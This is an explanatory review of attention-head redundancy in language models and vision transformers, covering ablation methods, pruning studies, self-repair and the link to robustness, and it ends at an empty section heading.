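# Attention-head redundancy in vision transformers: how it compares with language models and whether it bears on robustness

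## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to call one redundant?

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and moves information between them through an operation called attention. Transformers were introduced in 2017 for machine translation and now underlie large language models. Vision transformers apply the same design to images. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which are units that run in parallel, and even a mid-sized model has more than a hundred heads in total. Since 2019, researchers have found that many heads in language models can be switched off with little loss in performance. Whether this also holds for vision transformers, and whether it is related to how well they handle damaged or unfamiliar images, depends largely on what "redundant" and "robust" mean.

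### From image to tokens to heads

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, making as few changes to the language design as possible. The model cuts an image into square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into a vector and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to produce a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers in the ViT-Base model. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because attention alone doesn't account for where a patch came from. It also places a CLS token at the front of the sequence. This token is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image, and the classifier uses its final state to predict a label.

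The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in ViT-Base). Each layer has an attention step followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's current state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

Let $X$ be the residual stream, with one row per token, and $Z$ the same matrix after normalisation. Head $h$ multiplies $Z$ by three learned matrices to get queries, keys and values:

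$$Q_h = ZW_Q^h, \qquad K_h = ZW_K^h, \qquad V_h = ZW_V^h$$

It then compares every query with every key, using the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and mixes the values accordingly:

$$A_h = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_hK_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_h = A_hV_hW_O^h$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result, $A_h$, is the attention map: row $i$ records how much token $i$ reads from each token. The number $d_h$ is the width of the head, 768 / 12 = 64 in ViT-Base, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with the width. The last matrix, $W_O^h$, carries the mixture back to the full 768 dimensions, and the layer adds up what all $H$ heads have produced:

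$$X' = X + \sum_{h=1}^{H} A_hV_hW_O^h$$

Most papers instead lay the heads' results side by side and multiply the whole row by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equal to the sum over heads, because the large matrix can be cut into one block per head. The sum is more useful here because it shows that removing a head means dropping one term. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) extends the sum in CLIP, a model that learns from images paired with text, by splitting what reaches the CLS token into one term for each head and each patch. ViT-Base has 144 heads across all its layers, ViT-Large has 384 and ViT-Huge has 512.

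### How vision transformers differ from language models

Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, describes the study of vision transformers as like that of language models "but in a fun-house mirror". In a GPT-type model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, whereas in a ViT every token attends to every other. A GPT-type model also predicts the next token at every position, while a ViT classifier gives one answer per image from the CLS token, so only the CLS row of each attention map in the last layer can affect the answer. A language model looks up its tokens in a fixed vocabulary of some 50,000 entries and scores the same entries at the output. Image patches have no such vocabulary, and the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset are at best a makeshift one. The contrast is with GPT-type models only. BERT,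 an older language model on which much of the work on removing heads relies, also attends in both directions, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues copied the CLS token from it. Some image models, such as Image GPT, also predict the next token.

### Three meanings of "redundant"

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros and measured the model's score. If the score stayed about the same, they called the head "redundant given the rest of the model". Such a head is removable. Other authors call two heads redundant when they are duplicates, with nearly the same attention maps or outputs. Others call a head redundant when it is sample-independent, meaning that it does nearly the same thing whatever the input.

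A head can have the same attention map for every image and still carry information about the image. If every token always attends to the patch to its left, for example, the map never changes, but the head's output still depends on what that patch contains. A head carries no information about the image only if its output is also fixed.

An invented example shows how much the meanings of "redundant" can differ. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from other animals, and half the pictures show cats. A late layer adds up what three heads have written along one direction of the residual stream and outputs "cat" if the total exceeds 5.75. Heads A and B are identical, and each writes 1 if the picture contains a cat's ears and 0 if not. Head C always writes 5. Ablation means switching a component off, here by setting a head's output either to zero or to its average over all the pictures.

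| Ablation | Total, cat picture | Total, other picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 100% |
| A to zero | 6 | 5 | 100% |
| A to its mean (0.5) | 6.5 | 5.5 | 100% |
| A and B to zero | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| A and B to their means | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| C to zero | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| C to its mean (5) | 7 | 5 | 100% |

Either head A or head B can be removed alone, but not both. Testing heads one at a time and then deleting every head that passed would therefore destroy the classifier. Kadem and Zheng (2026) raise the same problem for ablation studies in general in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Michel and colleagues observed it in practice, finding that most heads could be removed individually but far fewer could be removed together.

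A duplicate head cannot always be removed on its own. Head outputs add, so two identical heads write twice as much as one, and a later layer may depend on the doubled amount. If the threshold in the example were raised to 6.2, setting A alone to zero would make the classifier miss every cat. Exact duplicates can always be merged, though, by deleting one and doubling the output matrix of the other. Head C carries no information about the picture, but the classifier fails without it because the threshold was set with C's constant 5 included. An engineer could replace C with a stored number.

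A head may also be removable even though it contributes to the output, because other components can compensate for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads in a language model is ablated, a later layer appears to take over its function. This is usually called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the remaining components make up about 0.3. A test based only on the final score will underestimate such a head's contribution.

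Researchers disagree about why this happens. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components oppose the earlier one all the time, rather than switching on after it is ablated, and that removing it merely ends this opposition. To test this, they took pairs of true and false statements and gradually varied the signal in a few key neurons from its normal value to its value for the opposite statement. A component that responds only to a failure should stay flat and then jump. Most instead responded linearly. Of 81 downstream components in four language models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The components were chosen for their link to words for truth and falsehood, and the test used only one task, so the result may not generalize to other heads, although a smaller test on GPT-2 Small found the pattern in seven of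 ten heads. If it does generalize, a removable head need not have a backup, because other parts of the model may have been cancelling some of its effect all along.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The table already contains the most important disagreement between the two methods. At a given token position, one can split a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and whatever varies with the input, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

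$$\mathrm{head}_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu_h$ and $\delta_h(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. If a head's output is fixed, $\delta_h(x)$ is already close to zero, so mean ablation barely changes the output and the model's performance can hardly change. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on the head's information about the input, but not whether it depends on the constant $\mu_h$.

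A head can be useful even if its output doesn't depend on its input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's warning that if a head always adds, say, 100, zeroing it may break the model even though the head ignores its input. The paper then mean-ablates the first-layer heads of a small transformer, replacing their outputs with averages. The squared error rises only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper concludes that these heads depend little on their inputs and are "comparatively less useful". The experiment supports the conclusion about inputs but doesn't show whether the heads are useful, because their average outputs stayed in the network.

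Large models do contain constants of this kind. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found individual activations in language models that are thousands of times larger than their neighbours and almost the same for every text. Setting four of them to zero at one layer of LLaMA2-7B cut its average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. These are single activations, not heads, but the analogy is close. The tokens that hold them draw most of the attention in later layers, which in effect adds a constant to the heads' output. Sun and colleagues also found such activations in many of the vision transformers they examined, where the activations again act as fixed biases.

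Zero ablation has a different weakness. Zero may be a value the head never produces, and later layers then receive a state unlike anything in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, for this reason, a pruned model selected by zero ablation has to keep more of its components to perform well. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component knew about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make later layers treat the input as some other input or as nothing they have met before. To keep spoofing as low as possible, they search for the constant $a^*$ that hurts least:

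$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,\mathrm{head}_h := a),\; M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original ones. In a test on GPT-2 Small, the model had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. So on this task, most of the importance that either standard method measures is damage from the substitute value, and the share is larger for zero ablation.

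Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between random samples of the problems. A small gap is expected if the heads' usefulness comes from the part of their output that varies with the input.

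An ablation may also remove only part of a head's influence. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all but the last four attention layers in CLIP with their averages, and accuracy barely changed. But they replaced only what those layers add directly to the final representation. Later layers still received the original signals, so the result does not show that one could delete the early layers.

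### Kinds of robustness

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that someone has altered slightly, and deliberately, to cause errors. In its strict form an image counts as correct only if the model $f$ gives the right label $y$ under the worst alteration $r$ within a size limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\lVert r\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r)=y\}\right]$$

Experimenters can't try every $r$, so they usually report accuracy against a particular attack, and a stronger attack may lower it. Corruption robustness is accuracy on images degraded by effects such as blur, noise and weather. These corruptions are not chosen to exploit the model's weak points, and the measure is an average over their types and strengths. Robustness to distribution shift concerns undamaged images of a different kind from the training images, such as sketches given to a model trained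 on photographs.

Kadem and Zheng use "robustness" in a fourth sense. They write that redundancy among heads "provides robustness", meaning that a model keeps working when some of its components fail or are removed. This property implies none of the other three, because removing a head leaves the image intact, while an attack, a blur or a change of style alters what every head receives. In the cat example, the classifier still recognises the cat without head A. But suppose a slight blur weakens the ears, so that A writes 0.3 instead of 1. B is identical and receives the same image, so it also writes 0.3, the total is 5.6, and the classifier misses the cat. Conversely, a classifier with a single ear detector would withstand the blur if that detector responded to blurred ears as it does to sharp ones.

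## How redundant are attention heads in language models?

Researchers can usually switch off any one head in a trained language model with little loss of performance. Published estimates of how many they can switch off together range from about 12% of a model's heads to more than 90% of the heads in one part of it. Much of this spread comes from differences in method. Some researchers delete heads and test the model without further training, some train it further so that the remaining heads can adjust, and some select heads separately for each input.

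### Deleting heads without retraining

Michel and colleagues tested two trained models. The first translates English into French, using a six-layer encoder to read the source sentence and a six-layer decoder to write the translation. It has three kinds of attention, each with 16 heads per layer: encoder tokens attend to one another, decoder tokens attend to one another, and in encoder–decoder attention, decoder tokens attend to the encoder's output. The second model was BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and had been trained further (fine-tuned) to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

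They began by zeroing one head at a time. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only 8 caused a statistically significant change in BLEU when zeroed. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches human ones, from 0 to 100. Four of those changes were improvements, and the largest drop was 0.53 points from a baseline of 36.05.

Next they took one layer at a time and zeroed every head in it except the best one. No layer of BERT lost more than 0.96 percentage points of accuracy, and none of the losses was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model also lost little, but its last encoder–decoder layer lost 13.56 BLEU points. Choosing the best head on the test data could exaggerate the redundancy, so they repeated the experiment and chose the head on separate data. Every layer of BERT could still be reduced to one head without a significant loss, but only half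 of the translation model's layers could.

Neither experiment shows how many heads can go from the whole model at once. BERT's 144 heads have far too many subsets to test, so Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by an estimate of their importance and removed them in that order, 10% at a time. The estimate starts from a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies the output of head $h$ and normally equals 1. The importance of the head is the average sensitivity of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on an input $x$) to that switch:

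$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{head}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{head}_h(x)}\right|$$

If the loss is roughly linear in the switch, turning it from 1 to 0 changes the loss by about the size of this derivative. The second form, which follows from the chain rule, shows that a head scores highly when its output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss. The absolute value is inside the average because a head may help on some inputs and hurt on others, and these effects would otherwise cancel. Scoring all heads together takes one forward and one backward pass per input, whereas testing each head of BERT separately takes 144 evaluations.

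With this ranking, they could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. On some other tasks they could remove more of BERT's heads, up to 60% for judging whether a film review is positive and 50% for judging grammaticality and recognising paraphrases. Ranking the heads by the loss from removing each one alone worked less well. But both rankings measure a head with the others still in place, so neither accounts for heads that duplicate each other.

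Michel and colleagues also pruned a smaller German–English model at every stage of its training. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the original BLEU score. So in this model, the split between important and unimportant heads developed during training.

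### Pruning with further training

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. Their translation models had 48 heads for each of the three kinds of attention. They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_h$ and continued training an already trained model with a penalty on open gates. The natural penalty is the number of gates that aren't zero, but a count changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't reduce it. They therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution between 0 and 1 that gives some probability to exactly 0 and to exactly 1. The expected number of open gates is then a smooth function of the distributions' parameters $\phi$:

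$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{translation}}(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. The gates do not depend on the input sentence. Nearly all of them ended up fully open or fully closed, so Voita and colleagues could delete the closed heads and run what remained as an ordinary transformer.

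When they gated only the encoder of an English–Russian model, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, they removed 44 of the 48 and lost 0.25 points. These shares are much larger than those Michel and colleagues removed, but the remaining heads had been able to adapt.

Before pruning, Voita and colleagues looked for heads with recognisable roles. They called a head positional if, at least 90% of the time, its strongest attention fell on the same neighbouring position, either the token before or the token after. They called a head syntactic if it identified a grammatical relation clearly more accurately than a guess based on typical word positions. For example, the subtitle model's best head for linking verbs to their subjects was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the guess. In every model, they also found one head in the first layer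 that attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

Voita and colleagues found that pruning removed the heads with identified roles last. Their model trained on subtitles still had heads for every one of these roles when only 17 encoder heads remained. Kadem and Zheng's review lists positional heads among the least important, but Voita and colleagues' paper ranks them among the most important and finds that pruning removes them last.

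Heads are less tied to particular roles than this suggests. As the number of heads fell further, some positional heads began to track syntax as well. Voita and colleagues had frozen the decoder so that it couldn't take over the work of deleted encoder heads, but the remaining encoder heads still could. Being able to remove many heads with further training therefore shows that fewer heads can learn to do the job, but not that the deleted heads had been doing nothing.

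In a second set of experiments, Voita and colleagues gated all three kinds of attention at once. They also trained models with the same reduced layouts from scratch. WMT refers to the news translation data, and the shares are of all 144 heads.

| Data | Heads kept: encoder / decoder / encoder–decoder | Share removed | BLEU after pruning | BLEU, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 / 48 / 48 | 0% | – | 29.6 |
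| WMT | 14 / 31 / 30 | 48% | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 12 / 21 / 25 | 60% | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| WMT | 5 / 9 / 12 | 82% | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 / 48 / 48 | 0% | – | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 13 / 17 / 31 | 58% | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 / 9 / 13 | 81% | 32.27 | 31.84 |

Small models trained from scratch did worse than pruned models of the same shape, so heads that a trained model can do without may still have been useful during training.

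The table also shows that redundancy depends on the kind of attention. Encoder heads disappeared first, and encoder–decoder heads survived in the largest numbers. Michel and colleagues found the same order without retraining. With only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, their model still reached BLEU scores of around 30, but removing more than 60% of the encoder–decoder heads ruined the translations. Encoder–decoder attention is the decoder's only route to the source sentence, so little else in the model could make up for its loss.

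The effect of removing heads also depends on the data. Removing about four-fifths of them lowered the score by 0.7 points on the WMT data, where sentences average 24 tokens, but by only 0.13 on subtitles, where sentences average 8.

### Are the removable heads copies of one another?

A model could have many removable heads because they duplicate one another, but ablation alone can't show this. Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Attention Redundancy*, compared the attention maps of all 144 heads in BERT directly. One of their measures takes the row of weights that a token has in head $h$ and in head $k$, computes how far apart the two rows are, and averages over the $n$ tokens of the sentence:

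$$D(h,k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{JS}\bigl(A_h[i],\,A_k[i]\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

Here $m$ is the average of rows $p$ and $q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that share no tokens. Bian and colleagues repeated the comparison with six other measures, three of which compare whole attention maps instead of single rows.

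Heads in the same layer or in neighbouring layers were more alike than heads in distant layers. The row-by-row measures separated the layers into three groups (the first four, the middle six and the last two), while the whole-map measures gave less distinct groups. Fine-tuning and the choice of task hardly changed the pattern, and even random sequences of tokens produced much the same groups. Bian and colleagues suggest that the markers BERT places at the start of the input and after each sentence may explain this, since they draw much of the attention in some heads regardless of the text.

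To test whether similar heads are unnecessary, they sorted the heads into clusters using random input, kept one head from each cluster, deleted the rest and then fine-tuned the model. On four of eight language tasks, they could delete 85% of the heads while losing less than 5% in performance. On two others, which both involve judging whether one text follows from or answers another, the limit was 75%. Results on the remaining two were unstable, possibly because their test sets were small.

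This is weaker evidence for duplication than it looks. Two heads with identical attention maps can still carry different information, because each applies its own value and output matrices to the tokens it attends to. The surviving heads could also have taken over the removed heads' functions during fine-tuning, as in the experiments of Voita and colleagues. Bian and colleagues left comparisons with other pruning methods for later, so it isn't clear that the pruning worked because they chose heads by similarity.

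Two theoretical papers instead attribute the surplus to having more heads than the task needs. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified model with $H$ heads and data with $F$ hidden features. Greedy pruning could remove close to $H - F$ heads, leaving roughly one per feature. In this model, a head with no relevant token must still attend to irrelevant ones because softmax weights have to sum to one, which produces a noisy attention map. The paper also finds that softmax variants that dampen such heads make the remaining heads more specialised.

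*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that performance on the simplified task it studies depends mainly on the total width of the keys across all heads. Dividing that width among several heads reduces interference between the relations the model must represent, until each head becomes too narrow. That would explain how heads can specialise even though some can be pruned safely. Neither theory predicts how redundant the heads in a real language model are, because nobody knows how many features or relations natural language contains.

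### Compensation after ablation

Self-repair, described earlier, can also keep the loss from an ablation small. *The Hydra Effect* measured it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The experimenters replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, a method called resample ablation. They recorded how much each later layer added to the score of the model's top answer, with and without the replacement.

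Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score but lowered it less after the ablation. The model compensated even though it had trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which could teach the network to cope with losses. Bian and colleagues tested dropout separately by training BERT-style models with different amounts of it. By one measure, heads became more similar as dropout increased, but another measure rose and fell irregularly, so dropout may affect how alike heads become.

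*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. It separates what a head adds directly to the score of the correct next word, its direct effect (DE), from the total change in that score when the head is ablated:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and for some words the model did better without the head. On average the repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small loss.

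Some of the compensation needs no backup component at all. Before a model computes its scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but this step, the change in the score is:

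$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_h$$

Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. Losing the head subtracts 0.51 from the score, but the 2% rescaling adds 0.30, so the score falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives a rough estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. For one head in a small model, on the words where that head contributed most, this kind of amplification occurred 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Michel and colleagues used zero ablation, so rescaling may have reduced some of the performance losses they measured. The paper itself suggests that self-repair may explain why they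 could remove single heads with so little loss in performance.

Compensation could also help explain why far fewer heads can be removed together than individually, because a large enough deletion also removes the heads that would have compensated. An informal post, *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, describes an example in Llama-3-8B. The model had to infer the rule "double the number and add three" from examples. With every head in layers 10 and 11 switched off, it still gave essentially the same answer, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. With layer 13 also switched off, heads in layer 15 became strongly active. This is a single toy task, and the strong attention in the later heads doesn't prove that they compensated for the disabled ones.

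### Inactive heads in large decoder models

Most large language models are now decoder-only. In many of their heads, most tokens attend chiefly to the first token of the text, even when that token carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head writes almost nothing into the residual stream. In 2024, Guo and colleagues called these heads dormant and found that the effect of zeroing a head in Llama-2-7B could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for sharing code.

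Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared twelve ways of scoring a head. Some use only the attention map, such as the average weight on the first token or the average entropy of the rows, which is low when each token reads from few others. Others use the size of the value vectors or of the head's output. The score that worked best for most models divides the average size of a head's output, taken before the output matrix, by the average for its layer:

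$$s_h(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (A_hV_h)_i\rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (A_jV_j)_i\rVert}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. For each input, they zeroed every head whose score fell below a threshold, and they raised the threshold to see how many heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

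On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, an average of 12.2% of the heads could be zeroed, ranging from under 6% for one Qwen model to over 20% for one OLMo model. Selecting heads by their attention to the first token gave an average of only 4.6% and worked especially badly for the OLMo models. A head can attend to several tokens with small value vectors and produce very little output, while a head that attends mostly to the first token may still have a sizeable output.

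"Inactive" is relative here, because to flag 15% of the heads in one OLMo model on MMLU, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.457, which includes any head whose output is less than about 46% of its layer's average. Many of these heads must have been writing something, but their small output is still useful evidence because it was measured in the intact model, where no self-repair has taken place. A head that writes little and can be zeroed with little effect on performance is more likely to be idle than one known only to pass an ablation test.

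The 12% also isn't directly comparable to the 40% that Michel and colleagues removed from BERT. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose new heads to zero for every input, so a head zeroed on one question may have been needed on the next, and the share that could be removed permanently may be smaller. On the other hand, their best score misses duplicate heads and heads that always write the same constant, because both kinds can have large outputs. The method also doesn't save computation as it stands, because the model must compute a head's output before the head can be scored.

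### Do the losses appear on harder tasks?

The share of heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero varied with the test. It was 21.4% on PIQA, which consists of two-choice questions about everyday physical situations, 14.5% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to, and 12.2% on MMLU. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 28.7% on PIQA to 7.5% on MMLU. Difficulty may be the reason, but the tests also differ in format. The prompts included five worked examples for each MMLU and WinoGrande question but none for PIQA questions.

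The older studies suggest the same pattern. Voita and colleagues found that pruning reduced performance more on long news sentences than on short subtitles, and Bian and colleagues had to stop pruning earlier on two tasks that require comparing texts. None of these experiments varied difficulty alone, so they make the pattern likely but don't establish its cause.

Multiple-choice tests probably understate the damage that removing heads does in ordinary use. The model answers in a single forward pass, and a small change in its scores often leaves the top choice in place. When it writes a long text, each word becomes part of the input for the next. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test long text generation, but they warn that zeroing one wrongly chosen head could spoil everything that follows. Low average damage per head can also hide a few heads that matter far more, such as the five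 heads, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, that mattered most for mathematics problems in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

### Which of the 2019 findings have held

Newer decoder models also don't need all of their heads on a given task, but there is less evidence that they can lose shares as large as those reported in 2019. Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the encoder heads from a translation model that had 48 of them, and they trained the model further to do it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did no retraining and zeroed at most 30% of heads, so their study neither confirms nor refutes a figure as high as 79%.

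The finding that heads in one model resemble each other also holds in several recent decoder models, at least for attention maps. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a few basic patterns explain more than half of the variation among all the attention maps. They showed this for a single input text, and part of the similarity comes from attention sinks.

It is less clear whether the same heads matter for all inputs. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on texts from other sources and found a correlation above 0.5 between the effects on the two sets of texts. They concluded that the most important heads are important in general. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, in the OLMo model they examined most closely, the proportion of low-output heads in each layer was similar across three tests. This is consistent with that conclusion, though different heads could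 have been inactive in each test. They also found that inactivity changed as a text grew longer. A head's importance seems to depend partly on the head itself and partly on the input.

In 2019, Voita and colleagues found that heads which put most of their attention on a single token tended to be the important ones. Applying this result directly to decoder models would be misleading, because there the same concentration is often a sign of an attention sink. The two findings are compatible, since Voita and colleagues left the end-of-sentence marker out of their measure, and such markers are common sinks. Attention weights alone don't distinguish strong attention to a neighbouring word or a grammatical subject, which brings in information, from strong attention to a token with a near-zero value vector, which brings in almost none.

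## Are heads in vision transformers as redundant as in language models?

Vision transformers also have many removable heads, and in their later layers different heads often have similar attention maps. Nobody has established whether their heads are more or less redundant than those of language models, because experiments on the two differ in the number of heads per layer, the removal method, the retraining afterwards and the task. The closest thing to a common test is a compression method that shares weights between heads, which reduced performance by about the same amount in a vision transformer and BERT.

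### Ablating heads one layer at a time

In *SHViT*, Yun and Ro (2024) ran experiments much like the single-layer ones of Michel and colleagues. They used DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes and has 12 layers with only 3 heads each. They also trained a version with 6 heads per layer so that they could compare more heads. The 3-head version classifies 72.14% of the images correctly, and the 6-head version 72.95%.

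They first measured how alike the attention maps in each layer are, using the average cosine similarity between heads. If one treats each map as a single long vector, the similarity of a layer with $H$ heads is:

$$s = \frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<k}\frac{\langle A_h, A_k\rangle}{\lVert A_h\rVert\,\lVert A_k\rVert}, \qquad \langle A_h, A_k\rangle = \sum_{i,j}A_h[i,j]\,A_k[i,j]$$

The result is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if no token attends to the same place in any two heads. Yun and Ro averaged it over 128 images. They then zeroed heads in one layer at a time and recorded the best accuracy they could reach, first with one head removed and then with only one head kept. Each table cell gives the result for the three-head version first and the six-head version second.

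| Layer | Similarity (%) | Points lost, one head removed | Points lost, one head kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 / 63.9 | 0.81 / 0.15 | 1.71 / 1.13 |
| 3 | 18.4 / 34.8 | 1.51 / 0.27 | 4.50 / 4.63 |
| 6 | 47.5 / 39.7 | 0.11 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 2.13 |
| 9 | 69.0 / 64.2 | 0.68 / 0.28 | 1.40 / 1.35 |
| 11 | 91.6 / 81.2 | 0.55 / 0.09 | 0.92 / 1.08 |
| 12 | 91.2 / 71.5 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.74 |
| Average of 1–7 | 42.2 / 45.3 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 2.10 / 2.66 |
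| Average of 8–12 | 78.3 / 64.8 | 0.60 / 0.16 | 1.11 / 1.31 |

The late layers look more redundant by both measures. In the six-head version, layers with more similar heads tended to lose less when only one head remained (the rank correlation over the twelve layers is about −0.83). But in the three-head version, layer 6 lost slightly less than layer 12, even though its heads were only about half as similar.

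High similarity on its own is weak evidence of duplication. Attention weights are never negative, so some overlap arises by chance. Two heads that each spread their attention evenly over an independently chosen random half of the tokens have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so the early layers' 40–50% may mean very little. In the last layer, only the CLS token's row can affect the answer, so comparing whole maps mostly compares rows that have no effect. The ablation results are stronger evidence, but they are best cases because Yun and Ro reported the most favourable choice of head.

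DeiT-Tiny appears less redundant than BERT, but the difference may come from BERT's much larger size and from the task BERT was tested on, which allowed only a few possible answers. Reducing DeiT-Tiny's third layer to one head lowered the model's score by more than 4 points, while in Michel and colleagues' version of the test, doing this to any single layer of BERT lowered the score by less than 1 point.

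Yun and Ro also found that the best-performing heads in the early layers attended to nearby patches, much like the filters of a convolutional network, while the heads that mattered little usually spread their attention across the image. They repeated the ablations on a half-width version of Swin-T, a vision transformer with 12 or 24 heads in its later layers. Keeping only one of those heads lowered accuracy by 0.95 points on average, and removing a single head sometimes raised it slightly.

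These results led to SHViT, a classifier with convolutions in its first stage and single-head attention in the later ones. Its largest version reaches 79.4% accuracy on ImageNet, so a good image classifier doesn't need several heads per layer. But unlike DeiT, SHViT has convolutions in every block, and it also divides the image differently, so its accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads.

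### Removing whole attention layers

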